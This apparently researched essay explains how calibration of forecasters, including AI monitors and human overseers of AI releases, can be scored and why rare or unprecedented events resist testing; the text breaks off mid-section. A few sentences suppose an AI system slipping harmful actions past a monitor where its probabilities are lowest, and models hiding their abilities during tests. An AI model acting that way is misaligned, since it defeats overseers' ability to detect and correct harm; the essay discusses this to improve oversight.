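# Measuring calibration of AI systems and human overseers on radical uncertainty

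## What calibration and radical uncertainty mean

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. A weather service can check its 70% forecasts by looking at the hundreds of days on which it gave a 70% chance of rain. If it rained on about seven in ten of them, the service is calibrated at 70%. Suppose instead that a company is about to release a new AI system, and someone on its safety staff estimates a 2% chance of a kind of accident that no AI system has ever caused. There are no earlier cases to count, and whether or not the accident happens, one outcome is too little evidence to tell whether the right figure was 2% or 20%.

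The two numbers look the same on paper, and people who decide whether AI systems are safe to use have to act on both kinds. The standard tools for measuring calibration come from weather forecasting, where forecasters can check their predictions against outcomes every day. It is much less clear what we can learn from these tools about how well a person or a language model (an AI system trained on text, like those behind chatbots) judges unfamiliar events. People have also argued for about a century over whether such events have probabilities at all.

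### Calibration, discrimination and three ways to score them

Rain forecasting is about the best case for measuring calibration because there are so many forecasts to check. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared almost 13 million forecasts with the rain that fell at 734 US stations over two years. They call forecasts well calibrated if, for every probability f, it rains on a fraction f of the occasions when the forecaster gives that probability. Most of the warm-season probabilities from the National Weather Service, the US government forecaster, failed that test. Its three-day forecasts for those months averaged 15.8%, but it rained 21.9% of the time. A few dozen forecasts would be too few to reliably reveal a gap of six points, but Bickel and colleagues had nearly 250,000.

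Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose three people forecast rain for the same ten days, and it rains on five of them. Anna says 80% on five days and 20% on the other five. It rains on four of her 80% days and one of her 20% days, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben knows only that it rains on half of all days in the area. This is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred within a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. Ben says 50% every day, so he is perfectly calibrated too, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. He lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Carl sorts the days exactly as Anna does but says 99% and 1%, so he discriminates as well as she does but is badly calibrated.

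In the rain data, discrimination fell with each extra day of lead time while calibration hardly changed. A forecaster who knows less about Thursday than about tomorrow can still be calibrated about Thursday by staying closer to the base rate, but this works only if there is a base rate.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is now usually defined as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Eight of Anna's forecasts miss by 0.2, adding 0.04 each, and two miss by 0.8, adding 0.64 each, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Ben misses by 0.5 every day, so his score is 0.25.

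Forecasters get their lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is p and says q should expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only (q − p)², which is zero only when q = p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Brier thought that forecasters who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it were fooling only themselves. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained on three occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. He also counted the error on "no rain", so both figures need halving to match the modern scale.

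MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows how to take the average apart. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Then

Brier score = f(1 − f) − D + M

where f is the overall frequency of the event, D is the average squared distance between f and the frequency in each group, and M is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and its frequency. Larger groups count for more in both averages. D measures discrimination, M measures miscalibration, and f(1 − f) is out of the forecaster's hands. Anna gets 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. Carl gets 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.036 = 0.196, still better than Ben.

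The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it depends on nothing else. The sign is flipped here so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. Anna gave 0.8 to what happened on eight days and 0.2 on two, so she scores −(8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2) / 10 = 0.50. Ben scores 0.69. Carl now drops behind Ben with 0.93, nearly all of it from the two days when he gave 1% to what happened. If he had given 0% on those days, his score would be infinite. MacKay considers this harsh penalty appropriate in some settings, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet.

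For rare events, the choice between the two scores matters a good deal. If the true chance is p and the stated chance is off by a small amount d, the error adds d² to the expected penalty under the Brier score, whatever p is. Under the log score it adds about d² / (2p(1 − p)), which is 2d² when p is one half and roughly 50d² when p is 1%.

Expected calibration error, a common measure in work on language models, does not measure discrimination. To calculate it, one sorts the forecasts into bins of similar stated confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. When Carl said 99%, it rained 80% of the time, and when he said 1%, it rained 20% of the time. Both gaps are 0.19, so his expected calibration error is 0.19.

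| Forecaster | States | Brier score | Log score, sign flipped | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% or 20% | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% every day | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Carl | 99% or 1% | 0.196 | 0.93 | 0.19 |

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which scores language models on forecasts of real events, uses ten bins to measure calibration error. The number of bins affects the result, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns, and so does the difficulty of the questions. On easy questions, a model that always states the same high confidence can have a misleadingly low error. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence has zero calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

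Binning can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the events a model puts at 62% happen 78% of the time, and an equal number that it puts at 78% happen 62% of the time. With five equal-width bins, all these predictions fall in the bin from 60% to 80%, where the average prediction and the actual frequency are both 70%, so the measured error is zero. Using ten bins separates the two groups, and the measured error is 0.16. Adding more and more bins doesn't solve the problem, because each bin then holds fewer cases, and *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no method can estimate the squared version of this error consistently without making assumptions.

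### Risk, uncertainty and radical uncertainty

All these measures need a group of cases to average over. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) calls a chance "risk" if one can calculate it or count it from similar cases, and uses "uncertainty" for situations where neither is possible. A gambler can calculate the chances of a die from its equal faces. An insurer can't calculate the chance that a house will burn, but can count fires among similar houses. A manufacturer thinking of expanding a factory faces uncertainty and has only an estimate, because too few decisions are similar enough to tabulate.

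Knight did not think the line was sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, and one can always form a class if the idea of similarity is loose enough. He also saw that one could instead group one person's past judgements across all sorts of situations and ask how often they were right. Employers did this informally when they chose whom to trust with decisions. Forecasting tournaments and tests of language models do it with numbers. But Knight observed that such a record concerns someone's powers "in a more or less defined field of prediction", and it may not hold outside that field.

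Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, argued that for some matters there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability: "We simply do not know." His examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, and the obsolescence of a new invention. He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he considered the weather only moderately so. He added that people still have to act, so they behave as if they had made a proper calculation.

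Kay and King revived the distinction for a later generation of economists in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They call uncertainty radical when it can't be removed by looking up the answer or described with a known probability distribution. Their standard example is Covid-19. They had written before the pandemic that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but Kay maintains that it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. King describes a meeting where CIA advisers told President Obama how likely Osama bin Laden was to be in the compound they proposed to raid. Their answers ranged from 30% to 95%, and Obama later said that the probabilities "disguised uncertainty".

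In its broad sense, "radical uncertainty" covers cases where there is no agreed basis for probabilities and cases where nobody can list all the possible outcomes. A new AI system can present both problems at once. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from AI, reserves the term for cases where analysts cannot conceive of all the relevant events. A pandemic would not by itself qualify under this narrower definition, because many people had already listed one as a possibility.

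Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of belief, so they hold that any event can have one. In *Truth and probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey (1931) proposed measuring a belief by the odds at which its holder would bet, which requires no past cases. The safety officer, for example, could say how much they would give for a ticket that pays $1 if the new system causes the accident. Someone who would give 30 cents for that ticket and 80 cents for one that pays $1 if there is no accident would spend $1.10 on a pair that always pays exactly $1. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and people avoid it by having probabilities that obey the ordinary rules. Kay replies that sensible people turn down most bets, since whoever offers one may well know more than they do, and that "I don't know" is usually the rational answer.

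That reply is not much use to an overseer of AI, because a company has to release its system or hold it back, and either choice amounts to a bet. But the Bayesian argument guarantees only coherence, not calibration. The adviser at 30% and the adviser at 95% could both have been perfectly coherent. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) estimates the chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, causes human extinction by 2070. Its estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how reference classes are chosen and combined. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* dismisses such figures as "pseudo-quantification". That seems too harsh as a general rule, since a number is easier to compare and correct than a phrase like "a serious risk". Still, it is fair to ask what track record supports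 any such number.

### Four grades of novelty

How well anyone can check a stated probability depends on how closely the event resembles past ones. Repeated events, such as rain at one weather station or a language model's answers to school arithmetic, happen many times under similar conditions. One-off events with close precedents include national elections and whether the next version of a model will beat the current one on an existing test.

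Unprecedented events are ones that people can describe in advance but that have no close past cases. Carpenter and colleagues quote an extreme example from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb carrying 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, with the wind from the southwest. An AI system helping someone build and use a biological weapon would be another example.

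Unforeseen events are ones that nobody had listed as a possibility, so no forecast of them exists and examples are available only in hindsight. In his newspaper column *Radical uncertainty* (2016), Kay imagines describing a smartphone in 1976 to the economist Milton Friedman, who would not have understood the description, let alone put a probability on the phone's invention. A reader once asked Kay which "black swans", or unimagined events, were most likely in the next five years. The reader had missed the point, because nobody can name an event that nobody has imagined.

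Forecasting questions can test judgement about repeated, one-off and unprecedented events, but not about unforeseen ones, because someone has to write the question before the outcome. Adding "something else" to the list of answers can show how much probability a forecaster gave to a surprise, but it doesn't produce a forecast of the surprise itself. Kay also objects that a question precise enough to score is often too narrow to be interesting. For example, "How will the Syrian war develop" becomes a count of refugees landing in Europe in 2016.

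An event's grade also depends on how one describes it. A particular accident may be unprecedented even if "a serious incident with a new AI product" is not. People can also turn unforeseen events into unprecedented ones by thinking of them. Carpenter and colleagues want to do this systematically by having one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and insurance underwriters estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause. This would produce estimates for more events, but the estimates would still be untested.

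### Overseers and the probabilities they need

An overseer is a person or AI system that judges whether another AI system's output or deployment is acceptable. Safety staff at a developer need to estimate the chance that a model, once released, will do serious harm or help someone else do it. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, need to estimate the chance that a model can do something their tests failed to reveal. Regulators need estimates of the likelihood and size of losses across an industry. Carpenter and colleagues expect firms, regulators or both to have to produce these estimates, even where regulation is light. An AI monitor, a model that reads another system's actions as they happen, needs to estimate the chance that each action will cause harm so that it can allow the action, block it or call a person.

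Part of this work needs only discrimination. If staff have time to review a hundred of yesterday's actions, a monitor that ranks the actions correctly is equally useful whether its probabilities are accurate or inflated. Deciding whether to release a model also requires calibration. Suppose a delay would cost $10 million and prevent an accident costing $1 billion. Release makes sense if the chance of the accident is below 1%. An overseer who gives a 0.5% chance to things that happen 3% of the time will wrongly approve the release, however well they can tell a safer model from a more dangerous one. Engineers can check a monitor's routine calls against thousands of outcomes and adjust its scale, but a release decision often depends on harms that have never happened, so they have no outcomes to use for a similar adjustment.

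## Theoretical limits on calibration for one-off events

Theoretical guarantees of calibration offer little help to an overseer who faces a single release decision and has no outcomes to check. Since the early 1980s, statisticians have looked for guarantees that anyone who reasons properly will be calibrated. The ones they found either hold only in the forecaster's own opinion or require a long series of outcomes.

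### Calibration by the forecaster's own lights

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considered a forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, sees what happens, and then forecasts again. He proved that if the forecaster is coherent, meaning that nobody could make a Dutch book against them, they must be certain of being calibrated in the long run.

When the forecaster says 70%, they believe there is a 70% chance of an error of +0.3 (it rains) and a 30% chance of an error of −0.7 (it stays dry), so their expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. Earlier errors don't change this, because the forecaster already knew about them when saying 70%. The average error on these days therefore shrinks towards zero as their number grows, like the average winnings in a fair game. The same is true of any other set of days, such as Mondays or days after a storm, as long as one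 picks each day before seeing its weather.

But Dawid calculated these expectations from the forecaster's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. That person's beliefs are coherent, but Kadane expected the weather to contradict them within a few days.

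Dawid found the theorem troubling. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature every evening that the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and over several years 80% of the maximums are above it. Anyone else would conclude that the forecasts are too low. A coherent forecaster has to attribute the whole record to luck, because they judged each day to be an even bet whatever had happened before. Strictly speaking, it is even incoherent for forecasters to notice that it rains on only 20% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain and to start saying 20% instead.

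Dawid chose to give up coherence here. He thought people should treat their own probabilities as doctors treat a statistical system for medical diagnosis, using them while they work and modifying or dropping them when they don't. He admitted that this isn't guaranteed to give better results. Kadane objected that no finite record can contradict a claim about the long run, and asked how bad a record would have to be before the forecaster should change anything. His question is fair, but overseers should still side with Dawid, because the alternative is to ignore evidence of their own mistakes.

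Dawid's forecaster also learns every outcome before making the next forecast, which people assessing AI systems rarely do. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that without this feedback, even a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated only under a further condition. Suppose 20 harms share a cause, and an evaluator gives each a 10% chance, believing that all 20 will happen if models have learned to hide their abilities during tests and that none will happen otherwise. These forecasts are coherent, but the evaluator believes the frequency will be either 0% or 100%, and the 20 forecasts provide no more evidence about calibration than one would.

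### Calibration on every possible sequence

Dawid wondered whether any set of beliefs that took account of its own track record could stay calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. An opponent who knows the forecasting rule, called Nature in this literature, can work out each forecast in advance. When the forecast is 50% or lower, Nature adds 50 percentage points and makes it rain with that probability. When the forecast is higher, Nature makes it rain with the probability that the forecaster gave to a dry day. It then rains on about 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and about 30% of the days with a 70% forecast, and no forecast matches the frequency of rain on the days it was given.

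The philosopher Belot discusses a much weaker test that any forecasting rule can still fail. The test sorts days into those with forecasts of at least 50% and those with lower forecasts, then compares the average forecast with the frequency of rain in each group. Any rule fails if it rains exactly on the days when its forecast is below 50%.

Forecasts do not affect the weather, but they do affect some of the outcomes that overseers predict. If an overseer says an accident is likely, the developer may fix the fault, and if the overseer says it is unlikely, staff may drop a precaution. An AI system trying to get harmful actions past a monitor is even more like Oakes's opponent, because it does best by acting where the monitor's probabilities are lowest.

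Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can get as close to perfect calibration as they like, on any sequence of outcomes, by choosing forecasts partly at random. This holds even if an adversary controls the weather and knows the odds that the forecaster will pick 40% or 60%, as long as the adversary has to settle the weather before the forecaster picks.

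In a later review, *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) sketch a short proof. The number of days is fixed, and forecasts must be whole percentages. The forecaster plays a game against Nature in which the forecaster loses, and Nature gains, the amount of miscalibration at the end. If Nature had to announce its plan first, including the odds of any coins it meant to toss, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain under the plan and round it to the nearest percent. Over enough days, the forecaster's loss would be tiny. By the minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's loss is the other's gain, a player who has a good reply to every announced plan also has a single randomised strategy that does just as well without hearing the plan.

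*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) proves that the error these strategies guarantee shrinks, in general, only as the inverse square root of the number of forecasts. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many forecasts, and the strategies give no useful guarantee for a single forecast.

Success at this game is also weak evidence of forecasting skill. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, and the other forecasts 50% every day. Both have zero miscalibration, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. The second forecaster is as uninformative as Ben was, and will remain perfectly calibrated without ever noticing the pattern.

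A stricter examiner could score odd and even days separately, which would expose the constant 50% forecast. But if two dry days alternate with two wet ones, half of the odd days and half of the even days are wet, so the examiner needs a different check, such as looking at days that follow two dry ones. Adding more checks still won't catch every ignorant forecaster. Foster and Vohra recount that Vohra and two colleagues proved in 2003 that some randomised strategy passes every check that a computer could carry out, on every sequence.

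Alvaro Sandroni proved that if a test produces a result after a fixed number of forecasts, and a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would very probably pass it, then someone who knows only the test can pass it with the same high probability. Doing so can require a strategy that is very hard to carry out. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a task for which no fast method was known when they wrote.

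Few professional forecasters are likely to be playing these games, but the results matter because they show that a long record of good calibration does not prove knowledge of the subject. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise with the Brier score instead, since it also rewards discrimination. The score still needs a benchmark, because 0.2 would be terrible for predicting sunrises but impressively low for predicting close elections. Having several forecasters answer the same questions avoids much of this difficulty, since a suitable test can then identify one who knows the true probabilities, if the group includes one.

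### Which past cases to count

Someone estimating the probability of a single event usually starts from a base rate, but every event belongs to many reference classes with different base rates. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among these classes the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in 1866, and Alan Hájek gave it an influential modern treatment in 2007.

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent that can make payments. Serious incidents followed 2 of the company's 40 earlier releases, 2 of the 10 releases that added a major new ability, and 1 of the 2 payment agents that other firms have released. The base rate is 5%, 20% or 50%, depending on which reference class one uses. Narrower classes contain more relevant cases but fewer of them, and no earlier release is exactly like this one. Freitas-Groff's estimates of extinction risk differed more than a thousandfold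 because of choices like these.

Interpreting a probability as a degree of belief doesn't solve the reference class problem. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) makes this point about medicine, where a doctor who reports a personal belief about one patient still has to decide which facts about the patient should shape that belief.

The limits on assessing calibration for one-off events are less severe when there are many such events. *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (Dawid, 1985) proves that any two forecasters who meet a strict enough standard of calibration must come to agree in the long run, even if no event repeats. The forecasts they agree on still depend on the information they use.

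Since 2018, computer scientists have worked on a version of this idea, called multicalibration, that needs only finite data. A model is multicalibrated over a list of groups, which may overlap, if its average probability is close to the actual frequency within every group. Suppose a monitor gives every action a 10% chance of causing harm. Half the actions involve coding, and 2% of those cause harm. The other half involve money, and 18% of those do. The monitor is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is off by eight percentage points in each group, so it is not multicalibrated over them.

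Engineers can repair such a model by finding a group in which the average probability differs from the observed frequency, shifting all the probabilities in that group by the gap, and repeating. If the group makes up a share s of the data and the gap is g, the shift lowers the Brier score by s × g². For example, correcting a gap of 0.1 in a tenth of the data lowers the score by 0.001. Since a Brier score can't go below zero, a model that starts at 0.25 will need at most 250 repairs of that size or larger.

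The same reasoning can settle disagreements between two models' forecasts. Suppose the forecasts often differ by at least ten points. Across the cases where the first model's probability is at least ten points higher, the models' average probabilities also differ by at least ten points. At least one average must therefore be five or more points away from the actual frequency, and with enough outcomes one can see which.

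A group that is absent from the data has a share of zero, so there is no gap to measure or repair. Two monitors could agree about every group in a company's logs and still assign probabilities of 1% and 40% to harm from an agent that runs laboratory equipment, if the logs contain no such agent. Putting the new agent into a broader group, such as "agents that use tools", does not solve this, because the guarantee for that group covers only the average over the tool users already in the logs, and the new agent may be nothing like them. The mathematics sets no limit on the error for a new group, so only experiments can show how badly a given model does on one. Rare groups are also a problem, because if one action in a thousand belongs to a group, collecting 100 examples takes about 100,000 actions.

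### Events that nobody listed

An overseer can't look up a base rate without knowing what event they are asking about. If they list every accident they can think of, and their probabilities for which one will happen first add up to 100%, they have assigned zero probability to an unlisted accident happening first. The obvious remedy is to add a catch-all category, "something else".

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone can sensibly put a probability on a catch-all category. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) collects the objections. Wesley Salmon thought the problem utterly intractable, and Richard Bradley asked what basis there could be for any figure, given that we know nothing about what the category contains. De Canson thinks the objection fails. Her example is someone who has never heard of short stories and wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel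 or a collection of poems. On her view, that person's beliefs already include the possibility that it is neither, and learning about short stories divides that possibility more finely.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that anyone can form a belief about all the other ways the world might be. They allow a more modest catch-all that covers only what a person suspects they may have left out. On their account, someone who doesn't suspect they have missed anything has no catch-all.

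*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a model in which the old probabilities stay in the same ratio to each other when a new possibility turns up. Suppose an investigator puts the cause of an incident at 60% operator error, 30% a software bug and 10% a hardware fault. A colleague then mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI system reads. If the investigator gives this 20%, the others shrink to 48%, 24% and 8%, still in the ratio 6:3:1. This reverses ordinary Bayesian learning, which rules out possibilities and scales up the rest. The model doesn't determine the 20%, which the investigator has to get from somewhere else.

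Steele and Stefánsson show that the rule can't hold in general. In one example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and conclude that they are having an affair. A friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise party. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship, so the ratio between the two old explanations has changed. The same could happen to the investigator. If the main evidence for operator error was a strange command in the log, prompt injection would also explain that command, so operator error should become less likely relative to the hardware fault. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratios should stay fixed only when the new possibility has no bearing on how the old ones compare.

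Steele and Stefánsson are more hopeful about planning for surprises in advance. Karni and Vierø (2014) had already extended their own model to people who expect to discover consequences that they can't yet imagine. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a policy-maker deciding whether to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, who might favour the scheme in every scenario they can describe and still reject it because of the catch-all, "something else". For example, if the listed scenarios have a combined probability of 90% and a net benefit of 10, and the catch-all has a probability of 10% and a net benefit of −200, the expected benefit is 9 − 20 = −11. One could use the same calculation to decide whether to release an AI system, but the result would depend almost entirely on the probability and net benefit assigned to the catch-all.

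Steele and Stefánsson offer one rule for choosing the probability of something you haven't listed. If you expect that thinking harder about what could go wrong would, on average, raise your probability of an unlisted fault from 5% to 15%, you should say 15% now. They defend this with a Dutch book argument, and exclude cases where you expect the extra thinking to distort your judgement. Like Dawid's theorem, the rule is about consistency, so an overseer could follow it and still give a very inaccurate probability.

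Steele and Stefánsson look to past surprises for evidence about the world. People can learn in what sorts of situations they have overlooked things before, and Steele and Stefánsson consider radical new technology a prime example. Past surprises can sometimes also yield a numerical estimate, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed and Good published in 1953. Suppose a company has logged 200 incidents with an AI product and sorted them by type, and 30 are the only one of their type. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 30/200, or 15%.

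We can see why by removing one incident from the log at random and treating it as if it hasn't happened yet. Its type will be new if no other incident in the log shares it, which is true of 30 of the 200 incidents.

The method doesn't require a list of possible types, which makes it unusually well suited to unforeseen events. But the estimate depends on how finely staff sort the incidents. If they file everything under five broad headings with dozens of incidents each, there will be no one-offs and the estimate will be zero. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful the new type would be.

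More seriously, it assumes a stable source, with each incident drawn independently from the same mix of types. This assumption can fail even for a single product if attackers copy one another, and it does fail when a new generation of AI is released. Suppose the 200 incidents involved a chatbot that could only write text, and its successor can run programs and spend money. The successor can cause types of incident that could not have appeared in the old log. The chance that its first incident will be of a new type could be far higher than 15%, and the company can't tell from the log how much higher. The company could instead count how many earlier launches had a first incident of a new type. But it would then have perhaps five launches to count instead of 200 incidents, and would have to assume that the next launch will resemble them.

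### Whether calibration means anything for a single event

Taken literally, it is meaningless to call a forecast of a single event calibrated. If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast was neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

The usual way to handle one-off events is to treat calibration as a property of the forecaster. Knight saw that one can group a forecaster's judgements about very different events. Dawid added that comparing those judgements with outcomes doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions, or even a "true" probability of rain on a given day.

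One version of the reply sets too weak a standard. *The calibration question* (1984) rejects long-run frequencies as irrelevant to the probability of any particular event, and defines calibration as a feature of a person's entire body of opinion. By that definition, every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated, including that of the person in Kadane's example who believes it rains on odd-numbered days. An overseer needs a standard that such a person can fail, so the reply has to rest on scored outcomes.

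A forecaster's record meets the sceptic's objection if the outcomes have been scored, and it can cover unprecedented events as well as familiar ones if someone wrote the questions in advance. But Knight's warning about relying on a record outside its own field still applies. The forecaster's past questions become the reference class, and it can be unclear whether a new question belongs in it.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability to each of 100 events, and 4 of the 80 routine events and 6 of the 20 unfamiliar ones happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall, because 10 of the 100 events happen, but the unfamiliar events happen three times as often as forecast. Scoring the two groups separately would reveal the problem, but only if someone had asked enough questions about unfamiliar events and waited for them to resolve.

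## How many outcomes it takes to test a forecaster of rare events

A forecaster who gives an accident a 0.1% chance will usually look right, because usually no accident happens. This is almost as true if the real chance is 1%. If the forecaster gives 0.1% to each of 100 independent events whose real chance is 1%, the forecasts are ten times too low, but the probability that none of the events happens is still 0.99^100, or about 37%.

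### What a clean record can show

Surgeons face this problem when none of their patients has yet suffered a particular complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that after n patients without the complication, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. If each patient independently has a chance p of the complication, the probability that n patients all avoid it is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

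It takes about 300 cases without an occurrence to show that an event's rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If the event occurs once, these numbers rise to about 470 and 4,700. An AI monitor may check 3,000 actions in an hour, but a company that releases ten models a year would need 30 years without a given kind of accident to show that fewer than 1% of its releases cause one, and its models would almost certainly change in that time.

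The formula gives the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, which can be far above the most likely rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The formula gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known rate of 0.15%. But suppose doctors expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and were 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, they should be 95% sure that it is below 0.11%. Most of that confidence comes from experience with the old agent. Overseers of a new kind of AI system may have no such experience, and starting from a supposedly neutral prior doesn't help much. After ten trials without an event, the priors compared in the paper give upper bounds from almost zero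 to 24%.

Using the upper bound to be cautious can also backfire. The newborn daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Taking 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder. The statisticians' best estimate of that rate, 1 in 14,000, gives about 5%. Similarly, if an AI monitor has never raised a false alarm and staff assume the highest false-alarm rate its record allows, they will take its first alarm too lightly.

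### What correlation does to the numbers

The 3/n rule assumes that events are independent, but actions by the same AI system rarely are. Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula from Leslie Kish, and *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies it to AI evaluation. If N events come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between events in the same group, the N events provide about as much information as N / (1 + ρ(m − 1)) independent events.

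Suppose an AI agent completes 30 jobs of 100 actions each without causing harm. If ρ, the correlation between actions in the same job, is 0.1, the 3,000 actions are equivalent to about 275 independent ones (3,000 / 10.9), and the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. If the actions in each job are either all safe or all harmful, they are equivalent to only 30 independent actions, and the bound is about 10%. Kish's formula describes the error of an average, so it is only a rough guide here. One also can't estimate ρ from a record with no harms, because there are no harms to check for clustering.

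Groups of related questions can also make the results of ordinary language model tests much less precise. On two popular tests, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for these groups could more than triple the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance could have moved a result. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as discarding eight of every nine questions.

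Correlation between groups is harder to correct for. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a million harmless actions are weak evidence about a flaw that appears only in circumstances those actions didn't involve.

### Choosing a score for small probabilities

Suppose the true chance of an accident is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for this error is (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. Someone who says 50.9% about an even bet incurs the same penalty. Under the log score, the expected penalty is

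0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

The log score, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), penalizes a tenfold error about a disaster about as much as saying 58% about an even bet. The error seems at least that serious, so the log score is the better choice when a test mixes rare events with common ones.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* how little rare events count under the Brier score. In their example, half the questions are even bets and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even bets scores about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but is moderately good on the even bets gets a better score, about 0.1 (lower is better).

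The log score has a smaller advantage over the Brier score when all the questions are about rare events. Its expected penalty for saying 0.1% when the correct probability is 1% is about 170 times the Brier penalty, but the log score also varies much more by chance. If one forecaster correctly says 1% and another says 0.1%, the expected gap between their average scores reaches two standard errors after roughly 1,100 independent questions under the log score and 2,000 under the Brier score.

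Even on ordinary questions, a hundred outcomes can be too few to show which of two forecasters is better. MacKay calculates that if two forecasters' predictions typically differ by ten percentage points, their average Brier scores over 100 questions must differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. In an example from *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), a forecaster with noticeable errors still has about a 15% chance of beating a perfectly accurate one.

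One wrongly recorded outcome can ruin a good forecaster's log score. Paleka and colleagues analyse a case where true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a share η of outcomes is recorded wrongly. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities then scores best by keeping every forecast between 2η / (1 + 2η) and 1 / (1 + 2η). If 1% of outcomes are wrong, the lower limit is about 2%. They cite error rates of 1–5% for questions that an AI search tool resolved.

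Errors like these would invalidate a test of 0.1% forecasts. If 1% of outcomes were mislabeled, about ten in every eleven recorded accidents would be mistakes. An examiner should therefore check every recorded accident by hand. It would also be sensible to announce in advance the lowest probability the scoring allows, so that a single answer of 0% can't produce an infinite penalty.

### Judging forecasters only after disasters

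After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. Suppose Dora and Erik assess 1,000 product launches, 10 of which lead to accidents. Dora puts the chance of an accident at 1% for every launch, and Erik puts it at 90%.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all 1,000 launches | Brier score, the 10 accidents only |
|---|---|---|
| Dora (1%) | 0.0099 | 0.98 |
| Erik (90%) | 0.80 | 0.01 |

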